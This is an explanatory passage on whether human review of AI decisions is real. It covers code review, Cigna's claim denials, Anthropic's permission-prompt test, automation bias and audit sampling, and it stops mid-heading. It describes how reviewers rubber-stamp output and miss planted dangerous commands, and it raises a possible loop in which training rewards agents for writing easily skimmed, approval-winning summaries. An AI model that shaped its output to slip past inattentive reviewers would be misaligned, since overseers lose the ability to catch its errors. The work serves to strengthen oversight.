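If AI produces more work than people can review, it might also be able to clear the excess. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 24 developers, most of them with heavy review loads, and 2,590 survey responses at a large multinational software company. Of those who answered the question, 56% said keeping up with the volume of reviews had become harder since AI-assisted coding arrived, and 22% said it had become easier.

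The researchers tested four measures of how much a developer used AI for review or saw AI comments on the code she reviewed. None was associated with less difficulty in keeping up. Developers who had used AI for review reported slightly more difficulty than those who had not. The interviews suggest this is because long review queues lead people to turn to AI, so the survey can't show whether the same developers would have been worse off without it.

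Nonetheless, about 78% of respondents said AI had improved the quality of their reviews, and 68% said it had made them faster. Faster reviews don't necessarily reduce the workload. A reviewer who cuts her time per change from three minutes to two can handle 30 changes an hour instead of 20, but if the number arriving each hour rises from 18 to 27, she is as busy as before.

Pressure also shortens reviews. Newman and colleagues found that 41% of respondents felt pressure to review faster at least half the time, and 35% were, at least half the time, less thorough than they wanted to be. One interviewee said of colleagues waiting for a review, "they want an approval, they don't want a review." These are self-reports from the 9% of invited developers whose responses the researchers used, and people who were unhappy about reviewing may have been more likely to answer.

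Public repositories give a broader but less precise picture. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) examined 33,596 pull requests that AI agents had written in popular GitHub projects. It found no recorded review for 61%, review by AI agents alone for 23%, and visible human participation in 16%. Projects that leave AI code unreviewed seem to leave much of their human code unreviewed too. In a comparison within the same repositories, people visibly took part in 30.1% of AI-written pull requests and 30.8% of human-written ones.

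People did participate differently, however. About a quarter of the human comments on AI-written changes were instructions to an AI agent, such as an order to fix a failing test, compared with under 2% on human-written changes. Duma and colleagues had to count pull requests without comments as unreviewed because they could not distinguish silent approval from no review at all. At the company that He and colleagues studied, half of all pull requests received silent approvals, so the 61% may include many that somebody at least opened.

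The trend in review coverage is mildly encouraging. According to *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026), AI-written pull requests go without review more often than human-written ones, but the share without review has fallen steadily. AI-written pull requests also merged faster than human-written ones in every month of the study. He and colleagues found the opposite at their company, where AI-written changes took about 22% longer from start to merge. Both findings can be right, because He and colleagues compared changes of similar size by the same author in the same month, while the figures in *3100 Opinions* are plain medians across projects.

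Developers say they are stricter with AI-written code. In a survey of 239 practitioners reported in *Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026), 61% said they require more evidence before approving it. When doubts remain, 44% said they would block an AI-written change, and 19% said they would block a human-written one. If they do this in practice, each review will take longer, and review capacity will fall as volume rises. But it is uncertain whether they do. Rahman and colleagues cite an experiment in which 385 developers judged proposed revisions. Telling them that an AI had written the code made no detectable difference, but they accepted more wrong revisions when the code was complex.

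### Two disputed cases outside software

A case from health insurance resembles the worked example. In 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that doctors at the American insurer Cigna had denied more than 300,000 requests for payment over two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. The system behind the denials, PxDx, checks each request against a list of the tests and procedures that Cigna accepts for the patient's diagnosis. When there was no match, former employees said, a company doctor signed the denial in a batch without opening the patient's file. "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time," one of them said. Cigna built PxDx more than a decade ago, and it is much simpler than an AI agent.

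At 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 denials take 100 hours. At three minutes each, they would take 15,000 hours, enough to occupy about 45 doctors full time for the two months. Alan Muney, who designed the system, told ProPublica that reviewing each denial manually would mean hiring many more medical directors, and defended the system as a cheap way to identify claims that Cigna had a right to refuse.

Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said that it had created PxDx to speed up payment for routine screenings, and that it was "incorrect" to say the system let doctors reject claims without examining them. It added that these reviews happen after treatment, so nobody goes without care because of them. The company did not answer detailed questions about the numbers.

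Policyholders filed a class action over PxDx in California in July 2023. Bloomberg Government's *Cigna Automated Claims Denial Lawsuit Gets Court's Go-Ahead* (2025) reports that on 30 March 2025 Judge Dale Drozd granted part of Cigna's motion to dismiss and let the rest of the case proceed. He found that the plaintiffs had not pleaded enough facts to support their claims for denied benefits, but allowed them to amend. InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit* describes a partial summary judgment, in which the judge also accepted Cigna's argument that three named plaintiffs lacked standing to claim that PxDx had denied their treatment. By August 2026 the parties were still gathering evidence. Their joint filing in *Kisting Leung et al v. Cigna Corp* (2026) records that Cigna had produced nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, and that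 the two sides had agreed to coordinate witness interviews with a second class action over PxDx in Connecticut. Whether a 1.2-second review satisfies the law was still undecided.

The other case concerns killing, and the evidence is harder to check. An April investigation by +972 Magazine (2024), based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers, described Lavender, an AI system that marks people in Gaza as suspected militants. In the passage Longreads (2024) reprinted, one source said staff often served only as a "rubber stamp" for the machine's decisions, and reported spending about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, just to make sure the target was male. According to the investigation, the army did not require officers to check thoroughly why Lavender had chosen someone or to examine the underlying intelligence.

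The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) dispute this. They reject "outright" the claim that their AI tools serve a policy of killing tens of thousands of people, according to Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024). In a statement published by The Guardian, *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024), the army denied using AI to identify militants and said that its analysts must examine each target independently. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, a commentary from the British defence institute RUSI, notes that nobody can fully verify the reported claims unless the IDF opens its systems to outsiders.

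The two figures differ in weight as evidence because the 1.2 seconds comes from Cigna's own documents, while the 20 seconds is one anonymous person's account of his or her own practice. If that account is accurate, the reviewer may have had time to tell whether a target was a man, but could not have had time to tell whether he was a militant, which the approval was supposed to confirm. An organisation measuring review time should therefore also ask what question its reviewers answer in that time.

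### Signs that review has become nominal

Review has become nominal when people approve decisions without checking them. An organisation can often detect this from records it already keeps.

*Seconds per decision* is the most direct sign, and an auditor can calculate its maximum without a log of clicks. One Cigna medical director denied 121,000 claims in the first two months of 2022, according to ProPublica. Those months had about 330 working hours, so she could have spent an average of at most ten seconds per claim, even if she did nothing else. The auditor can then compare that figure with the time it takes just to read a file. Averages can mislead, since a reviewer may spend twenty minutes on one claim and approve the next forty in a single click, so it's better to count how many approvals were faster than anyone could read the file.

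Long intervals prove less than short ones because a file can sit open while the reviewer is at lunch. *Who Approved This?* (2026), a study of AI coding agents at a financial technology start-up, measured the time from the opening of a pull request to its first approval, and cautions that this includes time when the author was still writing the code.

An organisation can learn little from the *override rate* until it knows how often the AI is wrong. In the worked example, the AI errs on 1% of claims, so a careful reviewer who catches 80% of errors and never spoils a correct decision would override 0.8% of the claims she reads. A low rate is therefore normal, but she would have only about a 5% chance of approving 375 claims in a row, so a run that long is reason to suspect that a reviewer isn't checking carefully. If the AI erred once in a thousand claims, the run would have to reach about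 3,750 to be equally suspicious. The insurer can estimate the error rate by having someone else re-check a random sample of claims without time pressure.

Appeals provide an outside check on the same number. If reviewers almost never override the AI but people who appeal usually win, the reviewers are probably missing errors. In 2023, the chair of a congressional committee said that members of Cigna's Medicare Advantage plans appealed about one in five refusals to authorise treatment in advance, and that about 80% of those appeals led to a reversal, ProPublica reported. These refusals are separate from the PxDx denials, which Cigna expected only 5% of people to appeal. Appealed cases are not typical, so the 80% is not an error rate for either system, but it is high enough to justify re-checking a sample of the refusals that were not appealed.

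*Silent approvals* were common long before AI agents wrote much code. *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (2026) cites earlier studies in which 64.7% of reviews had no comments and 18% amounted to "looks good to me". A reviewer may also have nothing to add to good work, so the trend for one reviewer on one kind of work is more informative than the level. If her approvals double and her comments do not, as happened at the company He and colleagues studied, she has probably changed how she reads. Requiring comments would spoil the measure, because a hurried reviewer can type "looks good to me" as quickly as she can click approve.

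A growing queue means that decisions are arriving faster than people can review them. A queue that stays short while volume triples and staffing barely changes should worry the organisation more, because reviewers may be rushing decisions or skipping them. To check, the organisation can measure the wait separately for decisions that received a careful review, and count those that received none.

It can also ask the reviewers. In the study of the financial start-up, the company's two engineers each answered privately whether they read every changed line of the code that agents had built, without seeing the other's reply. Reviewers are more likely to admit to skimming if their employer treats the answer as information about capacity and does not punish them for a workload it set.

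## Keeping reviewers attentive

A reviewer who has three minutes for a claim often won't spend them looking for errors, mainly because the agent is usually right. The capacity figures are based on the assumption that she will.

### Why attention moves to other work

If the agent errs on one simple claim in a hundred and a reviewer takes three minutes per file, she reads for an average of five hours before she comes across an error. Meanwhile, she has calls and e-mails to answer. Dealing with those brings an immediate result, which reading a claim closely almost never does, so her attention drifts to them.

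*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review by the psychologists Parasuraman and Manzey, explains that complacency occurs when people have several tasks at once and the tasks they do by hand compete with the automated one for attention. Experts are also susceptible. In a 2005 simulation, experienced air-traffic controllers had a device that identified conflicts between aircraft several minutes ahead. When it missed a conflict, considerably fewer of them noticed it than when they handled the traffic manually.

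*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) provided the first experimental evidence. In four half-hour sessions on a simple flight simulator, 40 people steered and managed fuel by hand while an automated routine monitored for malfunctions. They were supposed to catch any it missed. The routine's reliability stayed constant for some participants, at a high or low level, and alternated between the two levels every ten minutes for others. After about 20 minutes, participants with constant reliability were substantially worse at detecting the routine's failures than those with alternating reliability.

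Some of those people had a consistently poor routine, so a high success rate can't be the whole explanation. A steady pattern may also lead people to stop checking.

When participants only had to monitor, they detected failures very efficiently, whether or not the reliability varied. This suggests that the insurer should not ask its reviewers to answer the phone while they read claims. But the sessions lasted only half an hour, about as long as people could keep up visual attention in the vigilance studies Bainbridge cited, so the result doesn't show that anyone can monitor well all day.

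In *Attention and automation*, Young and Stanton propose instead that a person's capacity for attention shrinks when the workload falls. A reviewer with too little to do would then have less attention to give, even with no other task to distract her. If the first theory is right, removing competing work should help, but if Young and Stanton are right, removing too much could make reviewers less attentive. The 1993 result fits the first theory better, at least for short sessions.

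Inattention and misplaced trust lead to two kinds of mistake. In an *error of omission*, the system fails to signal a problem and the person doesn't notice it, as when the agent overlooks a forged receipt and the manager pays the claim. In an *error of commission*, the system gives wrong advice and the person follows it despite evidence against it, as when the agent labels an honest policyholder a fraudster and the manager refuses his claim, although his file contains proof of purchase.

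Fading vigilance tends to cause the first kind. The second happens when people don't look at contrary evidence, or look at it but trust the machine more. In one study, researchers gave pilots a false automated alert telling them to shut down an engine. All of them shut it down, yet in interviews the same pilots insisted that they would reduce an engine to idle after such an alert, not shut it down. An insurer therefore learns little by asking its reviewers how they would respond to bad advice.

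### A test with one dangerous command

Software companies can now test this on a much larger scale. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, can ask its user for permission before it runs a command. In August 2026, Anthropic began replacing these prompts on several plans with "auto mode", in which an automated check approves or blocks each command. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment Anthropic ran comparing the check with human approval.

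A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study. The testers knew someone was evaluating them, but not on what. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The command never ran.

Only 143 testers (13.6%) blocked the command. The share who blocked it fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The automated check blocked 937 of the same commands (89%) and did equally well regardless of session length.

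Combining the testers' review with the check would have helped very little. The check blocked 800 commands that testers approved, while testers blocked six that the check allowed. Requiring approval from both would have stopped 943 of the 1,053 commands, or 89.6%. The testers blocked about 15% of the commands the check caught, but only about 5% of the 116 it missed. Six is a small number, but it suggests that the testers were weakest on the commands where their review was most needed.

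Anthropic sells Claude Code and gains when customers can leave it running for longer. The testers worked in a test environment, not on their own projects, so a bad approval did them no harm. A developer who might lose a week's work could review commands more carefully. Anthropic does not report how often the check blocked harmless commands in this experiment, which matters because a check that blocked everything would have scored 100%. It also does not explain how it chose when to show the dangerous prompt, so testers who saw it late may have differed from the others in more than fatigue. The experiment is therefore better evidence that people click through permission prompts than that this check should replace those prompts. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems.

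Its usage data fit the experiment. Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, which proves little by itself because most of the commands are probably safe. But users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval. Plans come up less often than commands and describe the work in terms users care about, which may be why people read them. A quarter of interactive sessions also start in a mode that skips permission prompts. If an organisation adds more approval requests to make people careful, they may turn the requests off.

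Nonetheless, frequent approval doesn't always mean that a person has stopped supervising. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites another measurement by Anthropic, in which experienced users let agents proceed automatically more often than beginners did but also interrupted them more often. These users may have moved from being in the loop to being on the loop. However, the measurement concerns how often they interrupted, and an interruption is useful only if the agent is going wrong at the time.

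### Doctors given wrong advice

A permission prompt takes a second to approve and may look like a formality. Radiologists have more reason to examine a scan themselves, but wrong advice sways them too.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues (2023) in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on the standard scale of how suspicious a finding is. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating. The radiologists believed the suggestions came from a new AI product, but the researchers had made them up. The first ten were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

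| Readers | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong | Correct overall if 30% of suggestions are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 62% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 64% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 71% |

The last column applies the accuracy formula for human review to the error rate in the last 40 mammograms. The suggestions alone would have been right 70% of the time, so only the very experienced radiologists would have improved on them, by about one percentage point.

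The researchers chose a high error rate to get enough wrong suggestions to study, so these percentages don't describe clinical practice. A radiologist with a real patient might take more care, or less if her system had been right for months instead of for ten mammograms.

A 2025 study, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, found a similar pattern in brain scans. Nine readers examined 20 cases twice, with and without AI. On the scans where the AI wrongly marked an aneurysm (a bulge in an artery), inexperienced readers called 63.3% unremarkable without AI and 23.3% with it. The share fell from 60.0% to 46.7% for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 63.3% for very experienced readers.

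Each of those percentages comes from only 30 readings, so the study can't show that experts are immune, and the very experienced radiologists in the mammogram experiment clearly were not. But experience reduced the effect in both studies, so an insurer should be reluctant to assign its newest staff to check the agent, even though they cost less. It also needs a way for new staff to gain experience.

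### Whether reviewers lose their skill

Mitchell and colleagues argue that supervising AI agents wears down the attention, critical judgement and knowledge of the work that supervision requires. They sum this up as "oversight degrades the overseer". Their position paper draws on other people's studies.

The evidence that reviewers lose attention is stronger than the evidence that they lose skill. Attention can fade within half an hour, as it did in the flight simulator. A loss of skill is harder to show because researchers have to follow the same people over months and test them without the AI.

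Colonoscopy provides two such tests, with conflicting results. AI software can mark possible growths on the screen during the procedure. A 2025 study from Poland, which *Augmentation or erosion?* also discusses, compared colonoscopies that doctors performed without AI before and after their clinics introduced it. They found an adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of these procedures before and 22.4% after. The drop is large, but a before-and-after comparison can't rule out other causes, such as a change in the patients.

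Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers counted the colonoscopies in which the doctor found at least one growth of 5 mm or more.

Among the seven less experienced doctors, the share rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI and was 36.3% after the AI was removed. Among the six experienced doctors, it fell from 28.3% to 26.7% with AI and was 27.2% afterwards. Neither group showed a significant difference between the first and last phases, so there was no sign that the doctors had lost skill or learned anything lasting from the AI.

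This weakens the case for rapid loss of skill but doesn't rule it out. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval includes a fall of about five percentage points, close to the six-point fall in Poland. The less experienced doctors were gaining practice throughout the trial, which could have hidden a loss. Three of them also performed 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase.

For beginners, the greater danger may be that they never acquire the skill. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested this with programmers. According to InfoQ (2026), 52 mostly junior engineers completed two tasks with a Python library none knew. Half, chosen at random, could use an AI assistant, and everyone then took a quiz.

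According to Anthropic's summary of the experiment, the group with AI averaged 50% on the quiz and the group without it averaged 67%. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, but the difference was not statistically significant. Scores differed most on debugging questions, which matters for review because a reviewer has to see that code is wrong and understand why.

Participants' quiz scores seem to have depended on how they used the assistant. Those who asked it about concepts scored 65% or more, while those who had it write the code scored below 40%. The participants chose these approaches themselves, so the ones who asked questions may have been better or keener programmers to begin with. The quiz came right after the tasks and covered a new library, so it measured how much people had just learned, not whether experienced programmers forget what they know.

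Mitchell and colleagues add that poor review could make later systems harder to review. Developers use approvals to evaluate agents and sometimes to train them. If tired reviewers approve whatever reads smoothly, training may favour agents that write confident, easily skimmed summaries, which would make it easier to approve without thinking. Mitchell and colleagues suggest this feedback loop is possible but have not measured it. Even so, an insurer that plans to train its agent on its reviewers' approvals should first check how many of those approvals were careful.

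### What helps

Some experimental evidence supports holding reviewers accountable for the accuracy of their decisions. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) found that people made fewer errors of omission and commission when they expected to answer for their accuracy or their overall performance. But Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1998) found that telling professional pilots they were accountable made no significant difference. Pilots who already felt accountable were more likely to double-check the automation and made fewer errors, but this is a correlation, and careful pilots may be more likely to feel accountable in the first place.

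Accountability of this kind is easy to introduce, although reviewers who check more will take longer. It can't work if the employer rewards speed over accuracy, for example by tying a reviewer's bonus to the number of claims she clears, even if it has a policy on accuracy. Mitchell and colleagues therefore recommend removing such targets and not assigning reviews to anyone who benefits when the AI's output is approved.

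Training and extra reviewers are less dependable than they seem. In one line of research, training people about automation bias reduced errors of commission but not omission, though a programme for student pilots did reduce omissions. Teams have also been no better than individuals at noticing problems that an automated device missed. If the insurer asks for two signatures on large claims, the second reviewer should read the file without seeing the first reviewer's verdict. Otherwise, both may rely on the agent and on each other.

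Asking reviewers for a judgement before showing them the AI's answer works against errors of commission. A reviewer can't adopt a view she hasn't seen, and if she later disagrees with the agent, she has to find out why. Mitchell and colleagues recommend this to prevent anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees. They acknowledge early evidence that people may dislike systems that reduce overreliance.

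The quiz teams that Gor and colleagues studied also committed to an answer before seeing the AIs' answers. No comparison group saw the AIs' answers first, so the tournament can't show how much the order mattered. Committing first also did little to protect teams when an AI agreed with their mistake.

This remedy takes the most reviewing time, since the reviewer has to work out each case herself, so it makes more sense for a claim on a sinking house than for one on a windscreen. It also gives reviewers practice in deciding claims unaided, and the insurer can see from their first answers how accurate they are without the agent.

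Explanations are a weaker remedy for inattention. The two meta-analyses by Vaccaro and colleagues show mixed evidence on whether explanations improve results, and neither measured whether people paid more attention. Mitchell and colleagues point out that users rarely engage deeply with every detail of an explanation, and that an explanation can be wrong or anchor users to the AI's answer. A persuasive paragraph about why a claim is valid may only reassure a reviewer who has stopped opening the photographs. An explanation is more useful if it makes checking quicker, for example by linking to the policy clause and photograph the decision depends on.

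The insurer can also plant files with known mistakes among the real ones. There is good evidence that this works as a measure of attention, since Anthropic's experiment used this kind of test and revealed a problem that approval rates alone could not. There is less evidence that planted errors make people more attentive. The 1993 experiment gives some reason to expect this, because people monitored better when the automation's reliability varied, but nobody planted errors for them to find.

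Planting one error an hour would give a reviewer six errors to find in five hours instead of one. After 50 planted errors, the insurer would know her catch rate to within about 11 percentage points, if the true rate is near 80%. The insurer could then detect a large drop in her catch rate, but not a small one.

The insurer must make sure that a planted claim can't lead to a payment. It should also tell reviewers that it uses planted errors and what happens when they miss one. Mitchell and colleagues suggest responding to a miss with a break, a change of task or retraining. They warn that this monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance, and that people may start adapting their work to score well on the measure. For example, if all the planted errors are extra zeros, reviewers will learn to look for extra zeros.

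Breaks and rotation address the decline within a session. The fall from 17% to 5% in Anthropic's experiment suggests that shorter sessions might help, but most testers approved the dangerous command even early in a session. Rested reviewers can still approve a command without checking it if they expect nothing to go wrong.

Returning control to the person from time to time is better supported. *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* treats it as an established experimental finding that this can prevent complacency, and presents a computer simulation of the effect. The insurer could apply this by having reviewers decide some claims themselves before going back to checking the agent.

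Regular work without the AI might also protect skill. The main support for this is Bainbridge's argument that unused skills fade, but it is unclear from the colonoscopy studies how quickly that happens. Working without the AI is easier to justify for new staff, who still have to learn the job. The insurer could let them ask the agent what a policy term means but require them to decide the claim themselves, much like the programmers who asked about concepts. They would be slower than the agent, and the insurer would have to accept the slower work as part of training its future reviewers.

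### The cost in reviewing time

Most of these remedies reduce the number of claims the reviewers can read. The table's baseline is the five reviewers who can together check 100 simple claims an hour. The assumed time per claim rises from three minutes to five when a reviewer judges first.

| Remedy | Real claims reviewed per hour |
|---|---|
| None | 100 |
| One planted error in every 20 files | 95 |
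| Half a day a week of work without the AI | 90 |
| A ten-minute break in every hour | 83 |
| A judgement before seeing the agent's answer | 60 |
| All four | 43 |

Delay can grow much faster than these figures suggest. For a reviewer who already receives 18 claims an hour, one planted claim an hour would raise the mean wait from 27 minutes to 57. To avoid this delay, the insurer would have to add reviewers or send each one fewer real claims.

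Reviewers may still catch more errors by reading less, provided a remedy raises their catch rate by a larger factor than it cuts their reading. Judging first cuts the reading from 100 to 60, so the catch rate has to rise by more than two-thirds, for example from 45% to 80%. All four remedies together would have to multiply it by more than 2.3, which is impossible for reviewers who already catch 60% of the errors but plausible for reviewers who catch as few as Anthropic's testers did. The insurer therefore needs to know its reviewers' present catch rate before it adopts the remedies that cut reading the most. A few weeks of planted errors would give it a first estimate.

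## Choosing which decisions a person sees, and limiting the rest

The insurer's five reviewers can read at most 100 of the 1,000 claims its agent settles each hour, and fewer if the insurer adopts the remedies that keep reviewers attentive. At least nine in ten claims are therefore settled unread. The insurer can still choose which claims the reviewers read and limit the damage from mistakes in the rest.

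### When a review is worth its cost

For a single claim, the insurer can compare the cost of a review with the loss the review would prevent on average. If *p* is the probability that the agent's decision is wrong, *L* the loss if the error goes through, *c* the probability that the reviewer catches it and *k* the cost of the review, then she should read the claim if

p × L × c > k.

Suppose an error would cost £2,000, the reviewer catches 80% of the errors she sees, and a three-minute review costs £3. If the agent has a 0.5% chance of being wrong, the review prevents an average loss of £8, so it is worth doing. If the chance is 0.1%, the review prevents an average loss of only £1.60, which is less than it costs. The break-even chance is k/(cL), where k is the cost of a review, c is the share of errors the reviewer catches, and L is the cost of an error. Here it is about 0.19%, or one wrong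 decision in 533.

The threshold depends heavily on the size of the loss. If an error would cost at most a £20 overpayment on a windscreen, a £3 review pays for itself only when the agent is wrong at least about 19% of the time. If an error would cost £50,000, a one in 13,000 chance of error is enough to justify the same review.

An insurer that counts only its own money will set *L* too low for refusals. Wrongly refusing a claim saves the insurer money unless the policyholder appeals, but it may leave the policyholder without a roof. The insurer has to decide how much weight to give the policyholder's loss, because the formula doesn't determine it.

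It also leaves out the harm a reviewer does by overturning correct decisions. If she overturns 1% of them and each mistake also costs £2,000, reading a claim with a 0.5% chance of error adds almost £20 of expected loss and prevents £8. If having a colleague check her overrides before they take effect cuts the average cost of these mistakes to £100, the added loss falls to about £1 and the review is worthwhile again.

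### Ranking claims when reviewers are short of time

Once every reviewer is busy, reading one claim means leaving another unread. The insurer should then rank claims by the loss a review is expected to prevent per minute. The £8 claim takes three minutes to review, so reviewing it saves £2.67 a minute. A subsidence claim might have a 20% chance of a £40,000 error, which a reviewer would catch only 30% of the time after two hours' work. Reviewing it still saves an expected £20 a minute, so she should read it first even though she would probably miss the error.

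A risk score can do this ranking roughly. In the running example, the agent makes ten errors an hour, and reviewers who pick 100 claims at random catch an average of 0.8 errors an hour. Suppose a score places half the errors in the top tenth of claims. Reviewers who read that tenth will see five errors and catch four, which is five times as many with the same staff.

Reviewers may also read more attentively. One in 20 of the flagged claims is wrong, so a reviewer comes across an error about once an hour instead of once in five hours. Her mistaken overrides matter less too. To fix more errors than she introduces, she has to be more than 19 times as likely to correct a wrong decision as to spoil a right one, compared with 99 times on the full set. But flagged claims are likely to be harder. If they take six minutes each, the reviewers can read only half of them and will catch about two errors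 an hour.

The 900 unread claims contain the other five errors, a rate of 0.56%. If each error costs £2,000, each extra review would cost £3 and prevent an average loss of almost £9, so the insurer should hire more reviewers or slow the agent down. If each error costs £20, the insurer can reasonably leave those claims unreviewed.

The simplest score is a fixed rule, such as flagging every claim above £5,000. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) measures how much work such rules leave for people. It counts the actions in an agent's run that a fixed policy can't clear automatically, and plots how many tasks the agent completes as the number of permitted human interventions rises from zero. A designer can see from the curve whether two approvals per task would be nearly as useful as ten. However, the method assumes that the person would approve every action she sees,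 so it doesn't measure how many errors she would catch.

An alternative is to let the agent ask for help when it is unsure. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) lists as an open question how an agent can reliably know when to seek approval. There is some evidence that current agents can partly do this. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that its programming agent, Claude Code, stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. But Anthropic cautions that the agent may not be stopping at the right moments and may ask unnecessary questions. It stopped to offer the user a choice between approaches in 35% of cases, and to get approval or confirmation before acting in only 11%.

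### Training a system to hand over

The insurer cannot tell from a confidence score alone whether a reviewer would do better than the agent. Suppose the agent has a 70% chance of being right on each of two claims, one for a dented door and one for a cracked foundation. The reviewer would be right 90% of the time on the door and 55% of the time on the foundation. A threshold on the agent's confidence sends her both claims or neither, although she would improve only the decision about the door.

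In *learning to defer*, developers train a system to choose between answering a case and passing it to a person. *Predict Responsibly* (2017), by Madras and colleagues, is an early work on this problem, and Mozannar and Sontag later worked on it too. In outline, training penalises the system for its own mistakes and for the person's mistakes on the cases it hands over, sometimes with an extra penalty for using her time. The total penalty is lowest when the system hands over only the cases where her advantage over it outweighs any penalty for her time.

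The insurer would need a record of past claims with the right answer and the reviewer's own decision on each. An approval rule doesn't produce that record, because reviewers see the agent's draft before they decide. The insurer could get the missing data by asking reviewers to judge some claims before they see the draft, which would also help counter automation bias.

The system would fit the reviewers the insurer had when it collected the data. If those reviewers leave or get tired, the system may hand over cases that the people on duty can't judge. It may also hand over more cases than they have time for, unless the insurer limits the number.

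### Errors that no score flags

Both methods miss errors that the agent makes with confidence. If the agent finds nothing unusual in a forged receipt and its risk score is low, no reviewer will see it. In the example, five errors an hour go unreviewed this way.

The problem can also get worse without anyone noticing. If the insurer retrains its score on the errors reviewers find, the training data will include errors only from the kinds of claims the score already flags. A new type of fraud among the unflagged claims would not appear in that data, and the score would seem as accurate as before.

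The insurer therefore has to use part of its review capacity to check randomly chosen claims, so that it can learn how often the score is wrong. Suppose reviewers take ten of their 100 claims an hour from the unflagged 900, in place of the ten lowest-scoring flagged claims. They would miss at most about 0.4 errors an hour that they would otherwise have caught, and would catch about 0.04 in the sample, so the sample is a poor way to stop errors.

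To find out how large a sample has to be, let *q* be the share of decisions that would fail an audit. One randomly chosen decision passes with probability 1 − q, and all *n* pass with probability (1 − q)^n, if the failures are independent of one another. The chance of finding at least one failure is therefore

1 − (1 − q)^n.

In a 40-hour week, the insurer would sample 400 unflagged claims. With an error rate of 0.56% and reviewers who catch 80% of the errors they see, *q* is about 0.44%, and the chance of finding at least one error is 83%. The reviewers would find an average of 1.8 errors a week. If they found eight in one week, the insurer would have good reason to think the score had stopped working.

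| Share that would fail an audit | Audits for a 50% chance of finding one | For a 90% chance | For a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69 | 230 | 459 |
| 5% | 14 | 45 | 90 |
| 10% | 7 | 22 | 44 |
| 25% | 3 | 9 | 17 |

A run of clean audits doesn't rule out a substantial failure rate. If 10% of decisions would fail an audit, 17 random audits would still all pass about one time in six. Clean audits are even weaker evidence when failures cluster. For example, if all the bad decisions come from one repair garage, a sample that misses that garage will find none of them.

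Reviewers should not be able to tell which claims are in the random sample. If they know a claim was not flagged, they may read it less carefully, and the insurer will underestimate how many errors the score misses.

### Auditing whether anyone understands the work

An auditor can also check whether people understand a sample of the work they are responsible for. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) proposes this for companies that develop the most advanced AI systems and use AI to write much of their code. An auditor picks a piece of work, such as an experiment or a change to how the company trains a model, and asks the people responsible to explain it.

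The meeting resembles the oral defence of a thesis. It might last up to 90 minutes, and the contributors get too little notice to study work they never understood. They may use an AI assistant to find and display files, but not to analyse the work or answer for them. For every important aspect of the work, at least one contributor must be able to explain the design, how the code behaves and why they made the choices they did. For the findings, it is enough for somebody to show that they know them and have considered them properly. Nobody has to explain why a neural network behaves as it does, since no one in the industry fully can.

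The auditors give the team a pass, a conditional pass or a failure. After a failure, the company must pause the release of anything that depends on the work, even for internal use, until the team has corrected the shortfall. After repeated failures, a department can lose its authority to release products. Contributors can appeal, and the proposal bars the company from disciplining them for what an audit reveals, because people who fear for their jobs have more reason to cram or bluff.

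According to the sampling formula, if 25% of the contributions would fail an audit, 17 random audits give a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. Bodkin and colleagues consider 17 a modest number for three months. At a failure rate of 5%, the company would need 90 audits for the same chance, so they suggest also auditing work that shows signs of inattention, such as a large change that nobody commented on.

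Bodkin and colleagues base part of their case for the audits on a study of pull requests in public AI projects from 224 organisations. Between early 2024 and mid-2026, someone other than the author consistently reviewed about 80% of changes with no detected use of AI. But reviewers' comments per thousand lines fell to 46% of the early 2024 rate on those changes, and to 36% on changes with signs of AI use. A company that tracked only whether reviews took place would have missed this decline. The decline is weaker evidence about how well reviewers understood the code, because they may need fewer comments per line when code is longer or more repetitive. Bodkin and colleagues treat such figures only as a guide to where to look.

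No company has yet tried comprehension audits. The grading standards are untested, and auditors would have to be as expert as the people they question. There are few such auditors and few companies to hire them, so an auditor may hesitate to fail a client. The proposal also assumes that AI review can't replace human understanding until someone proves it adequate, which people who want to fully automate AI research would dispute. Finally, a team could pass an audit on work that contained a serious fault, because a pass would show only that someone was in a position to look for one.

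Bodkin and colleagues wrote for AI developers and warn that the method may be hard to extend more widely. The insurer could still try a small version by picking a settled claim each week and asking the person who oversees that type of claim why the agent paid it, without letting her ask the agent.

### Reviewing plans or single steps

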